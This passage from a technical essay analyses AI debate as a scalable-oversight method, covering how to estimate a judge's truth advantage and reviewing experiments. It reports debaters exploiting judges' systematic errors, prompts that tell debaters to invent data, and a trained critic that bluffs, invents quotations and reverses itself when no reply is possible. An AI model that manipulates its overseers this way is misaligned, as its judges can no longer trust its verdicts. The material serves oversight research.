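| Extremal | Cancels inflated scores if both rise by the same amount | Can reduce a long argument to one step the judge understands | Flaws nobody can find, and rebuttals the judge can't follow |
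| Causal | Cancels the advantage of an empty sign, but destroys the sign's value as evidence | Can separate genuine signs from empty ones if the judge can check them | Signs the judge can't check |
| Adversarial | Cancels weaknesses that both sides can exploit equally | Can remove weaknesses the opponent is able to explain | Weaknesses that favor one side or role, or that the judge won't recognize |

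## Measuring truth advantage and skill on a real judge

How badly these failures will affect a particular judge depends on quantities that a developer can estimate before training. One is the truth advantage, d, with today's debaters. A more useful one is the rate at which d changes as debaters become more skilled, because training will raise their skill.

### Collecting the verdicts

The developer needs questions that someone can already answer confidently but the judge cannot. Khan and colleagues kept a reading-test question only if every annotator with unlimited time got it right, fewer than half of those with 45 seconds did, and everyone in the untimed group agreed it was unambiguous. They also chose science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, that their judges were unlikely to have read.

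Debaters of several strengths then argue these questions. For example, a single model can supply them all if we select its best argument out of 1, 4 or 16. Each debater should face copies of itself as well as the others, and should argue for both the true and the false answer to every question. Each question should also be debated in both speaking orders, since otherwise an advantage from speaking first could be mistaken for an advantage from being right.

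The judge should read some transcripts twice to show how much of its error is fresh noise, which debaters can't exploit. Suppose it is right 73% of the time. If all its errors were fresh noise and every debate were equally difficult, two independent readings of the same transcript would disagree 39% of the time. If they disagree only 15% of the time, fresh noise accounts for 15/39, or about 38%, of the variation in its verdicts. The other 62% stays the same from one reading to the next. Some of it comes from differences between questions and some from lasting errors that debaters might exploit, and repeated readings can't separate the two.

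Most of GPT-4-Turbo's errors as a judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments seem to have persisted across repeated verdicts. Taking the majority of three verdicts raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points, from about 79%, and further votes did not help. If all its errors had come from independent noise in each verdict, three votes would have raised accuracy to 89% and nine votes to 98%.

Human judges gained more from voting. Pooling up to six people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But each person had read a separately generated debate on the question, so pooling may have averaged out weak arguments as well as the judges' mistakes. Isolating fresh noise requires the same judge to reread the same transcript.

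### Fitting the model

The developer can now fit a logistic regression, a standard method that finds the values that best predict the verdicts. For each debate,

log-odds that the true side wins = d₀ + k × average skill + skill gap ± order effect

Here d₀ is the truth advantage between debaters of zero skill, and k is the change in d for each unit of skill. The order effect is added when the true side speaks first and subtracted when it speaks second.

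The developer also estimates the skill values from the verdicts. Each debater gets separate ratings for true and false answers, as in the two-rating version of the model. k is the slope of the best-fitting line when the difference between each debater's two ratings is plotted against their average. Only differences between ratings affect the verdicts, so the developer can set any one debater's skill to zero.

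The regression should also let each question have its own difficulty, because pooling easy and hard questions makes d look smaller than it is. It should use the judge's verdicts instead of its stated confidence, unless the developer has checked that the confidence is accurate. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident even when swapping the positions of the two answers reversed its verdict.

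### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a weak debater and a strong one, and has already averaged out the order effect. The figures are invented.

| Debater on the true side | Debater on the false side | True side wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 73% | 0.99 |
| Strong | Strong | 66% | 0.66 |
| Strong | Weak | 91% | 2.31 |
| Weak | Strong | 34% | −0.66 |

The even matches give d directly, and d falls from 0.99 to 0.66. In the uneven matches, the skill gap helps the true side once and hurts it once, so the gap is half the difference between their log-odds, or about 1.5. The slope k is therefore −0.33/1.5, or −0.22. As a check on the model, the average log-odds of the uneven matches should equal that of the even matches, and both are 0.83. A large mismatch would mean that the formula does not describe this judge.

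If this linear trend continues, d would reach zero when both debaters are 4.5 units more skilled than the weak debater, or 3 units more skilled than the strong one. Beyond that point, the judge would be wrong more often than right.

Testing this forecast requires a lot of data. With 200 verdicts for each even match, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a 16-point fall to a 2-point rise, so the difference is not statistically significant. If accuracy does fall from 73% to 66%, an experiment of this size has only a one in three chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80%, the usual target for statistical power, requires about 680 verdicts for each match.

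Even with 680 verdicts, the developer would know that training is likely to hurt but not how much training is too much. If those verdicts gave the same percentages, the interval for k would run from about −0.38 to −0.07. With the steeper slope, d would reach zero about 3 units above the weak debater, and with the shallower one, about 13 units above.

Widening the range of skill reduces the number of verdicts needed to estimate the slope precisely. If the strong debater were 3 units better instead of 1.5 and the slope were the same, accuracy would fall to 58%, and about 160 verdicts per match would be enough.

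These counts hold only if the verdicts are independent, which is rarely true when several debates share a question. Suppose the 680 verdicts are five on each of 136 questions, and verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.3. They then give about as much information about the judge's accuracy as 310 independent verdicts. Using the same questions for the weak and strong debaters recovers some of this loss, because a hard question lowers both figures.

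### Ratings from a debate tournament

Khan and colleagues used a procedure close to this one in 2024, with models that are now old. They called one debater more persuasive than another if it won more than half of their debates, with each arguing both sides of every question. This definition doesn't depend on which answer is right, so a developer can measure skill on questions that nobody can check, though measuring truth advantage still requires known answers.

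Their 20 debaters came from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of Claude. The researchers varied the debaters' strength with best-of-n and by having a second model criticize a draft, which the debater then revised. In each of four rounds, debaters faced opponents of similar standing, and each match covered 291 questions. On a scale where an unselected Claude 2.1 scored zero, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 scored 141 Elo points and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 scored −60. The difference equals about 1.2 in log-odds.

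The researchers averaged win rates over the two sides before computing these overall ratings, and averaging first can understate a skill gap. In the worked example, the strong debater wins 91% of the time with the true answer and 66% with the false one. The average, about 79%, corresponds to a gap of 1.3 instead of 1.5.

The gap between the debaters' ratings for correct and incorrect answers grew with overall persuasiveness, which is consistent with a positive k. Khan and colleagues also had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, and luck on particular tournament questions could not explain this because the questions were new.

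With the strongest models tested, AI judges were right 54% of the time after consultancy, and human judges 78% of the time. Both groups were much more accurate after a debate.

One match shows how much the ratings depended on the judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8 debated GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32, and three AI judges read the same transcripts. The weaker debater won 18% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 25% with Claude 2.1 and 30% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. These win rates correspond to skill gaps of 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8, respectively.

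AI judges' ratings also didn't reliably predict human judges' results. AI judges rated Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 sampling 139 Elo points above GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, but human judges got very similar results with both. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and AI judges probably differ in what persuades them.

The closest published counterpart to k comes from Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who related their agent score difference to a measure of each model's capability. They used 100 school mathematics problems, five debaters (some of which had a calculator) and GPT-4o mini as the judge. The slope was positive in all four versions of debate, from 0.7 to 2.0. In four versions of consultancy that differed only in length and in who spoke first, it ranged from −7.2 to 6.8. Such a wide range suggests that five debaters are too few to determine a slope.

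The paper's measure of capability also has a drawback for this purpose. It is the average score a model earns from the judge, assuming the model argues more often for the answer that scores better. When two copies of a model debate and speak simultaneously, the judge's probability for the true answer determines both this average and the score difference, so they tend to rise together even if the models are equally persuasive. The paper does not report this, but it follows from the definitions. Win rates against *other* debaters avoid the problem.

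### A test with planted manipulations

A developer can also plant a known trick in a debate and measure how far it moves the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did this with human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. (This is not the team whose reasoning judges rewarded refusals.) They based the debates on four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both drew on the same story and were told not to invent facts.

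The researchers generated one plain debate for each story, then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals and left the other side's unchanged. They tried four manipulations: anchoring the judge on facts presented early, writing at greater length, using professional-sounding jargon, and arguing with logical fallacies. For each story, they applied each manipulation to each side in two versions, which made 64 manipulated debates and 68 in all. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they identified the culprit.

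The analysis used a signed logistic model. It predicts the log-odds of choosing side A as

α + βX

where X is 1 if side A was manipulated, −1 if side B was, and 0 if neither was. The constant α captures any general preference for side A, and β is what a manipulation adds to the side that uses it. In the noisy-convincingness model, β is a skill gap that the experimenter has created.

The estimate of β was 0.37. On average, a manipulation moved the vote 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Switching the manipulation from one side to the other therefore changed the vote by about 17 points. The estimates for the four manipulations ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

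Near an even split, 8.6 points is worth about 0.35 in log-odds. If only the false side used such a manipulation, it would overturn any truth advantage smaller than 0.35, so a judge who had been right between 50% and 59% of the time would become wrong more often than right. Across the interval, this limit ranges from 0.12 to 0.58. With a truth advantage of 1, the judge's accuracy would fall from 73% to 66%.

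Liu and colleagues showed each manipulated debate to six AI judges. They kept it only if at least one judge changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed away from it, and otherwise generated another. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and an unscreened set might have had a smaller effect on people. But training also selects arguments, and does so much more heavily, so the screening doesn't necessarily make the figure too high as a guide to trained debaters.

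The signed model assumes that a manipulation helps either side equally, but the raw votes look less even. Participants chose side A 71% of the time in plain debates, 67% when side A was manipulated and 50% when side B was. Nearly all of the effect seems to have come from manipulating side B. But only 72 people judged plain debates, so this asymmetry could be due to chance.

A more important asymmetry for forecasting is whether a trick helps false answers more than true ones. If a trick adds 0.6 to a false argument and 0.1 to a true one, d falls by 0.5 once both debaters learn it. Pooling the two hides this, because the average of 0.35 looks like a gain in skill that would cancel in self-play.

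The study's published counts allow a rough check. Participants were right 51% of the time in plain debates and about 52% in manipulated ones, where each manipulation appeared equally often on the culprit's side and the rival's. This suggests that the manipulations helped both sides about equally. But the samples are small enough that the difference in log-odds could be as large as 1 in either direction, and no debate had manipulations on both sides, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if both sides used them.

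Speaking order is a clearer problem. Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference could also be due to the stories where the accuser spoke first being easier.

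The estimate of d depends heavily on whether speaking order mattered. If the average truth advantage was the same in both pairs of stories, then d was about 0.08 and speaking first was worth 0.45. If order had no effect, then d was about 0.53 in one pair and −0.36 in the other. Running every story in both orders would have separated the effect of order from differences between the stories. The estimate of β is more reliable, because the researchers manipulated both sides of every story.

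Asking judges whether they noticed anything wrong would have been a poor substitute for the experiment. About 55% of participants reported bias in manipulated debates, compared with 49% in plain ones. Those who correctly named the manipulated side chose it less often than the others did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at identifying the culprit.

### Where the measurements can mislead

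Unoptimized debaters can make the truth look easier to argue than it is, because current models often concede when they have to defend a false answer. Khan and colleagues found that rewording a small part of a consultant's instructions made it concede on an extra 3% of questions. They advise developers to use debaters' ratings, never the judge's accuracy, to guide improvements, because a concession gives the judge an easy correct verdict.

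Concessions alone could explain the worked example. Suppose the weak debater concedes in 20% of the debates in which it defends the false answer, and the judge gets all of these right. An overall accuracy of 73% then means the judge was right in only 66% of the remaining debates, the same as with the strong debater. The fall in d would come from the strong debater's refusal to concede, and further training might not lower d at all. A developer should count concessions separately and estimate d and k from the debates without them.

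A measured d also leaves out tricks that no debater has discovered yet. In the detective study, debaters were told which manipulations to use, and the study did not test whether training would produce them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues raise the related concern that all experiments of this kind rely on a model simulating dishonesty when it is told to argue for a false answer. A model that has learned deception through training may deceive more effectively.

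How a developer varies skill matters for the same reason. In the 2024 tournament, the biggest differences in persuasiveness came from the choice of underlying model. A larger model may have more knowledge and reason better, which probably helps true arguments, whereas training one model against a judge may mainly teach it what persuades that judge. The slope could then be positive across models but negative during training. Comparing one model at different levels of best-of-n comes closer to training, and repeating the measurement on checkpoints saved during training is better still.

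Questions with known answers may not represent the questions a developer cares about. Someone was able to establish those answers, which suggests that good evidence exists and that a debater can point to it. Suppose d is 1 on questions people can check and −0.5 on questions they cannot. A developer who tests the judge only on the first group would expect 73% accuracy, but accuracy on the second group would be 38%. Collecting more verdicts on the first group would not reveal the difference.

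A partial check is to sort the known questions by difficulty and see whether d falls as they get harder. If d is 1.5 on the easiest third, 1 on the middle third and 0.5 on the hardest, the average of 1 is a poor guide to even harder questions. Khan and colleagues took a similar precaution with their human judges, who practised on easy questions with feedback and then judged hard ones without it.

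Changing the subject can matter as much as changing the difficulty. In earlier trials, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate and judge questions from ten other tests, with no hidden text. On nine of them, debate was less accurate than the best single-model method. We can infer little about d from these results, because judges could rely on their own knowledge and debaters sometimes struggled to make a plausible case for the wrong answer. The results do show that success on the reading test is weak evidence of success in other subjects.

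## Comparing the predictions with debaters that were optimized

A developer who has estimated d and k still needs evidence that debaters under pressure behave as the formula predicts. Several research groups have optimized debaters by training them, selecting among their outputs or rewriting their instructions, and each experiment tests part of the formula. The researchers report percentages, so the log-odds figures below extend the model and are not published results.

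### Two debaters with the same job

When two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, their skill should cancel. Judge accuracy should then change during training only if d changes.

Arnesen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on debates about 1,252 reading-test questions and tested it on 433 others. They used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and fine-tuned it on human verdicts, which made its stated confidence a better guide to its accuracy. The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its contests against the version from before self-play, so its skill had risen by about 1.55. Training raised judge accuracy by 4 points, which is about 0.23 in log-odds at the average accuracy of 77%. Dividing 0.23 by 1.55 gives a k of about 0.15.

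The truth advantage therefore grew slowly. If the trend continued, another 1.55 of skill would add fewer than four points. The estimate is rough because each contest combined two debates with the sides swapped, which makes the better debater win more often than in single debates. The true k may therefore be larger.

The debaters also quoted more after self-play, with 96% more quoted words in their speeches. This probably helps the true side more, since the story is likely to contain more passages that support the true answer. Consultants trained against the same judge used about 70% fewer quoted words than before training, although this drop was barely significant. In their second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from their first.

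The consultants also seem to have learned tricks that worked mainly on one judge. Arnesen and colleagues had a second judge, an untrained GPT-4o, evaluate the same models at different stages of training. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. One would expect this difference if the consultants had learned the first judge's systematic errors and the debaters had learned something more general.

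By varying what the judge read, the same experiment separates the effect of comparing two arguments from the effect of rebuttal.

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, scored separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, read together | 75% |
| A debate with replies | 77% |

An accuracy of 72% for the separately scored arguments implies a d of 0.94. With that d and a fixed bar, the lone-advocate formula predicts 66% for a single consultant, close to the 68% observed. Replies added at most two percentage points, or about 0.11 in log-odds, and even that may be due to the debaters' different training. Debates with one turn, in which nobody could reply, were as accurate as debates with two. The experiment therefore supports the model's account of comparison but provides little evidence that rebuttal helps.

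Arnesen and colleagues note that the only earlier attempt to train debaters for this purpose, in 2023, found no significant increase in judge accuracy. That attempt used the same reading test, so the evidence for a positive k is mixed even on that test.

### Beyond the reading test

A wider set of tasks gave weaker results. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine sets of questions, using 128 questions from each. Three of the sets hid an article from the judge. The others, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, hid nothing. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from a 7-billion-parameter model to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

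Debate beat consultancy on every set. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when there was an article to quote from, but made little or no difference on most other tasks. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though the increase was smaller than in Khan and colleagues' ratings.

Best-of-n sampling had little effect on judge accuracy, which looks like the cancellation the model predicts when both sides search equally and the judge's errors follow a Gumbel distribution. But the researchers had a language model choose the most persuasive candidate instead of using the judge's own scores. The search therefore did little to select directly for the judge's errors, so the result is weak evidence about how those errors are distributed.

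The 2024 experiments also included a better test of the lone-advocate formula, which predicts that a very persuasive advocate will win almost as often with a false answer as with a true one. Kenton and colleagues found that consultants defending the answer they would have chosen themselves convinced the judge equally well whether that answer was right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge did a bit worse when the model's choice was right and much better when it was wrong.

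Another group generated 100 wrong answers to school mathematics problems, with supporting proofs, and had seven models debate them against the right answers in front of four judges. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge's own answer. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate, which suggests a k close to zero.

However, this tournament probably did not measure a general skill. The GPT-4o judge ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first among the seven debaters and GPT-4o fifth. The judge from the Llama 2 family ranked a larger Llama 2 model first and GPT-4o last. If debaters win partly because they resemble the judge, a higher rating is weak evidence that they explain mathematics better. Seven debaters are also too few to detect a slope as small as 0.15.

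### Breeding more persuasive instructions

Developers can also apply optimization pressure to a model's instructions while leaving the model unchanged. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) started with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One prompt tells the debater to use statistics, and another tells it to invent data. Debaters using these prompts competed in tournaments of debates on the reading test. After each tournament, the researchers discarded the lower-rated half of each family and had a language model write variations on the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations with Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes.

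More persuasive prompts also produced more accurate verdicts. With the smallest model and ten questions, the correlation between a prompt's Elo rating and the judge's accuracy on new questions was 0.89. This suggests a positive k, but the correlation covers every family of prompts, including one that the researchers deliberately bred to be bad by discarding its best members. A debater told to argue incoherently will lose debates and give the judge nothing useful to read, so including such prompts makes a high correlation easy to get. The correlation is little evidence of how a good debater differs from an extremely persuasive one, which is the range a forecast has to cover.

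In one run, rational prompts improved fastest at first and led the ratings for most generations, but deceptive prompts overtook them in the last two, which suggests that extrapolating from earlier ratings can mislead. A developer who had stopped at generation 18 would have concluded that this judge rewards reasoning over deception. Deception doesn't necessarily lower judge accuracy if both sides can use it equally well, but inventing data is probably more useful to a debater who lacks real evidence. For this reason, Reedi and colleagues warn against using persuasion as the only objective.

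They also ran the same procedure but rewarded pairs of prompts when the judge reached the right answer. This often gave better accuracy on the questions used for selection. But prompts selected for persuasiveness usually lost less accuracy on new questions, and the gap between old and new questions was up to 14 percentage points smaller. The biggest differences came from very small question sets, some with only three questions, which are easy to overfit. With 100 questions and the middle-sized model, selecting for truth had a slight advantage.

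### Selecting solutions that survive criticism

The experiments so far gave both debaters the same role. In newer work, one model usually proposes a solution and another criticizes it, so the developer can optimize either role alone. The lone-advocate formula predicts problems when the developer optimizes a proposer without a critic. Adding a critic should help if it reduces the convincingness of wrong solutions more than that of right ones, or, in the rebuttal model, if r is larger than r′.

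Arcadia Alignment tested these predictions with a nested form of best-of-n. For each problem, they sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in longer debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique. An optimized critic picked the critique that left the judge least convinced of the solution. An optimized proposer then picked the solution that remained most convincing to the judge.

Optimizing the critic can change which solution wins. Suppose one solution convinces the judge 90% of the time against a typical critique but only 20% of the time against the best one, while another convinces the judge 70% and 60% of the time, respectively. A proposer would choose the first solution if it expected typical critiques, but the second if it expected the best ones. If solutions are vulnerable to strong critiques because they are wrong, a stronger critic should make the proposer's choices more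 accurate.

The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which had to give its verdict in one word. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems because each needed more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500. It chose programming problems, visual puzzles and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Sonnet had solved each problem in at most 60% of its attempts, which left room for improvement.

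On the ten programming problems, selecting up to 20 solutions with no critic raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and reversed the fall in accuracy. It also reduced judge hacking on the Lean proofs. Giving the proposer more thinking time instead did not prevent the fall in accuracy on the programming problems, so the critic's effect did not come only from the added text. These results support both predictions, though the visual puzzles show that a lone proposer doesn't always get worse under this much pressure.

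Optimizing the critic by choosing the best of 10 critiques, rather than using a typical one, made no detectable difference to proposer accuracy on any of the three kinds of problem. Arcadia Alignment don't consider this conclusive, because their estimates become noisier as selection concentrates on fewer critiques. It's also possible that stronger critics matter only once a proposer has learned to beat ordinary ones.

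A follow-up comment on the study suggests that the additional critiques help in a different way. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming problems with both a critic and a rebuttal. In the noisy-convincingness model, random variation in critique quality is much like fresh noise, so averaging reduces it without requiring a better objection.

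One of the programming problems shows why optimizing a critic might do so little. The task was to calculate the average number of moves a random walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a star with two arms, each one move long, the proposed formula gives 6, but the right answer is 5. The walker takes two moves to visit one arm and return to the centre, then an average of three more to reach the other arm.

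A weak critique tested this case, calculated 6, and reported that the formula matched. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique tested the same case, calculated 4, and reported that the formula was refuted, and the judge's confidence in the solution fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment present this as a successful counterexample. The formula does fail in this case, but both critiques calculated the wrong number. The selected critique made an arithmetic mistake that happened to support a true conclusion. A judge who accepts such a mistake could just as easily reject a correct formula.

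On another problem, even the best critique contained no working counterexample, and optimizing the critic lowered accuracy. The rebuttal model predicts this if selection makes objections more convincing but no more informative, so that r′ rises and r doesn't.

Rebuttals from the proposer raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles, but on the Lean proofs they lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate. A rebuttal can reduce both r and r′, because the proposer can answer an invented objection or explain away a real one. On the Lean proofs, the proposer probably explained away too many real objections. The debaters also had no private space to think, so critics often suggested several false flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

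### Training the critic as well

Reinforcement learning can apply much more pressure than choosing among 20 solutions. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to act as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Each training step used 512 debates, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250.

The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training. It ended higher than when the proposer faced the same judge without a critic, but lower than when the reward came from the true answers. The judge became much less accurate because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language without raising a real objection. In debates where it spoke twice, the critic often agreed with the solution first, then called it incorrect in its final speech, when the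 proposer could no longer reply.

A growing side bias can explain how a proposer keeps improving while its judge gets worse. The table extends the earlier example of a judge who leans towards critics, where d was 1, the debaters were equally skilled and 75% of solutions were right.

| Lean towards critic | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 73% |
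| 1 | 50% | 12% | 60% |
| 3 | 12% | 2% | 33% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 25% |

With a lean of 3, the judge is wrong about two-thirds of the time, but a right solution is still more than six times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training still favors right solutions. The difference in reward shrinks from 46 percentage points to 10, so learning should be slower. With a lean of 6, almost every solution loses, so the proposer has hardly anything to learn from.

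The researchers acknowledge that the experiment is only an illustration. The published curves come from one random seed, and the researchers had put more effort into the debate instructions than into those for the lone proposer. When they replaced the judge with a copy of the debater, the new judge could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start, and training with and without a critic gave similar results. Even this judge rejected more correct solutions as training went on, but more gradually.

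Kenton and colleagues got a better result in their 2026 training runs. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The table shows the highest accuracy that the proposer, Alice, reached on problems outside the training set.

| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
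| Judge, after a debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The published 99.9% probability that debate was better is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this.

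The results after the peak matter more for a forecast. Alice's accuracy fell without a critic, even as her rewards kept rising, but stayed near its peak when there was one. A developer without true answers cannot see when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

The judge's verdicts also stayed informative for longer with a critic. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation between verdicts and truth, which declined steadily when Alice trained alone. The lone-advocate formula predicts a decline, though nobody has fitted it to these runs. With d equal to 1 and half of the solutions right, raising the advocate's skill from 0 to 4 lowers the correlation from 0.24 to 0.07, because the judge comes to accept almost every solution.

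These benefits depended on restricting the critic, Bob. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate, and Kenton and colleagues say in their summary of the work that accuracy collapsed. The table for the biased judge explains part of this, since a proposer who always loses learns very little, but it doesn't explain why accuracy would fall. Perhaps the few debates that Alice won rewarded something other than correct answers.

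### How the debaters changed during training

Alice and Bob's win rates against each other could not show whether they were still learning, so Kenton and colleagues also had each debate slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for the first 40%. They found no clear sign of strategies beating one another in a cycle, but they compared only nearby versions, so they could have missed a slow cycle.

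Rewards influenced Bob's behavior more than instructions did. His standard prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and put the truth first. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and he ended up behaving much as he did when the prompt told him to attack. This supports the earlier warning about concessions. A developer who measures d on untrained debaters may be measuring their obedience to the prompt, which training removes.

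The same thing happened when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she followed the instruction and sometimes revealed it. Training then brought her accuracy back to about its usual peak, so the rewards must have favored right answers strongly enough to overcome the prompt. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because an instruction to mislead is probably easier to remove than a learned habit of misleading.

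The training runs also provide evidence about which of the judge's errors a model can learn. The gap between rewards on training problems and rewards on new problems was fairly small when an AI judge supplied the reward, and much larger when the reward came from true answers. Using only a fifth of the training problems widened both gaps, especially the one for true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to particular problems. This agrees with the prediction that training exploits systematic errors, since memorized argument-level errors would be useless on new problems. Reedi and colleagues' finding that persuasive prompts transfer well also fits this prediction, but good reasoning transfers too, so transfer alone does not show that a debater is exploiting the judge.

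### Why the mathematics results differ

The proposer improved in both mathematics experiments, but the critic ruined the judge's verdicts in one and helped preserve them in the other. Kenton and colleagues think this is partly because the models had different amounts left to learn. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and the researchers had limited it to short reasoning. The Gemini model started out solving slightly fewer problems than its judge, which could solve about 67% of them, and then improved.

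An easy task can affect the critic as well as the proposer. If 90% of solutions are right, a critic that must always object has a real flaw to point out in only 10% of debates, so it spends most of its practice making correct work look wrong. If 65% are right, it has a real flaw to point out in 35% of debates. Harder problems therefore give the critic more reason to learn to find mistakes, as long as it can find them.

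The strength of the judge probably matters too. A judge that can solve two-thirds of the problems can check many of a critic's claims. When Kenton and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning and limited it to fewer than 50 words, Bob turned to bluffing and invented quotations, much like the critic in the Qwen experiment. This is better evidence than a comparison between the two experiments, because only the judge changed. The critic's ability also matters, since Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

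Judge strength might also explain when a rebuttal helps. A rebuttal from Alice made the weakened judge more reliable but did not help the standard judge, which was already reliable. Arcadia Alignment's judge became less reliable after rebuttals on Lean proofs, where a persuasive defence may be hard to distinguish from a correct one. In both cases, a rebuttal helps if it removes more false objections than true ones.

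In both experiments, the critic had an advantage because it had the last word and could tailor its attacks to a solution it had already read, whereas the proposer had to prepare for any attack. Kenton and colleagues limited Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run. The Qwen critic could use up to 768 tokens (several hundred words), and in some debates it spoke twice. The formula treats this kind of advantage as a fixed side bias, but in these experiments it grew as the critic learned to use it. A forecast should therefore allow side bias to change during training, just as it allows d to change.

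Kenton and colleagues are not very concerned about what Bob says, because they keep only Alice's first answer when they deploy the model. They compare him to a highly motivated defence attorney, who makes the strongest case whether or not it is true. On this view, a critic who wins too often only forces Alice to be more careful. The comparison holds only while right solutions still win noticeably more often than wrong ones, and the runs without word limits show that training can eliminate that difference.

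The two groups that compared trained critics with untrained ones reached different conclusions. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, an ordinary critic was as good as an optimized one. But when Kenton and colleagues kept the critic fixed while Alice trained, the results were no better than with no critic at all, and sometimes worse. These were preliminary runs that used a different model as critic, so the comparison is confounded. Both results could still be right under the noisy-convincingness model. The proposer doesn't learn under best-of-n, so a fixed critic remains a fair match for it. Under reinforcement learning, the proposer can keep improving until the critic no longer matters, which makes it a lone advocate again.

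### Predictions that still need a test

| Prediction | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizing a lone advocate makes the judge less reliable | Arcadia Alignment; Kenton and colleagues | Supported, except on visual puzzles |
| Accuracy in self-play changes if d changes with skill | Arnesen and colleagues; school mathematics | Small rise on the reading test, none in mathematics |
| Criticism helps if it hurts false answers more | Arcadia Alignment; Kenton and colleagues | Supported in direction, but without estimates of r and r′ |
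| Training learns errors shared by many arguments | Kenton and colleagues; Reedi and colleagues | Indirect support |
| The tail of the judge's errors limits the benefit of search | None | Untested |

None of the experiments with a proposer and a critic tests pure cancellation, because the two roles are not symmetric. A unit of skill at solving problems doesn't necessarily offset a unit of skill at attacking solutions, even when one model has both. Accuracy could hold steady in such a debate because the skills cancel, because useful criticism makes up for growing persuasiveness, or because a word limit stops the critic from improving.

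The experiments with assigned answers come closer to testing the formula, but judge accuracy in even matches is not enough on its own. Both debaters in these matches have the same skill by design, so the formula can fit any change in accuracy by changing d. A test has to compare even matches with uneven ones, as the earlier worked example did. The figures published by Arnesen and colleagues do not allow this comparison, because they give judge accuracy for even matches but combine each uneven pair into a single win or loss.

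Searching among 20 candidates also reveals very little about the tails of the judge's errors. In the earlier calculation for a lone advocate, the three error distributions gave accuracies within eight points of one another at 16 candidates, and ten programming problems are too few to distinguish them. The differences become large at around 1,000 candidates. A search that large would be impractical with 50 critiques for each solution but might be feasible with none.

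The model's most worrying prediction is about questions where the false side is easier to argue, but no training run has yet started from questions known to be like this. Mathematics problems are a poor test of the prediction because a wrong answer usually contains a mistake that someone can point out. All of these optimization experiments used AI models as judges, so they provide little evidence about how long a human judge would stay accurate against the same debaters.

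The most useful test for a developer would be to estimate d, k and side bias before training, forecast the judge's accuracy, and compare the forecast with a full training run. Arcadia Alignment plan to compare their best-of-n results with training runs, which would test part of this. They expect the slope of accuracy against win rate to carry over to training better than the accuracy itself, because reinforcement learning should move further along a similar curve. If the slope changes during training, as it might have when deceptive prompts took the lead in the last two generations, even careful measurements at the start would give the wrong forecast.

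## Changing the debate when the model predicts failure

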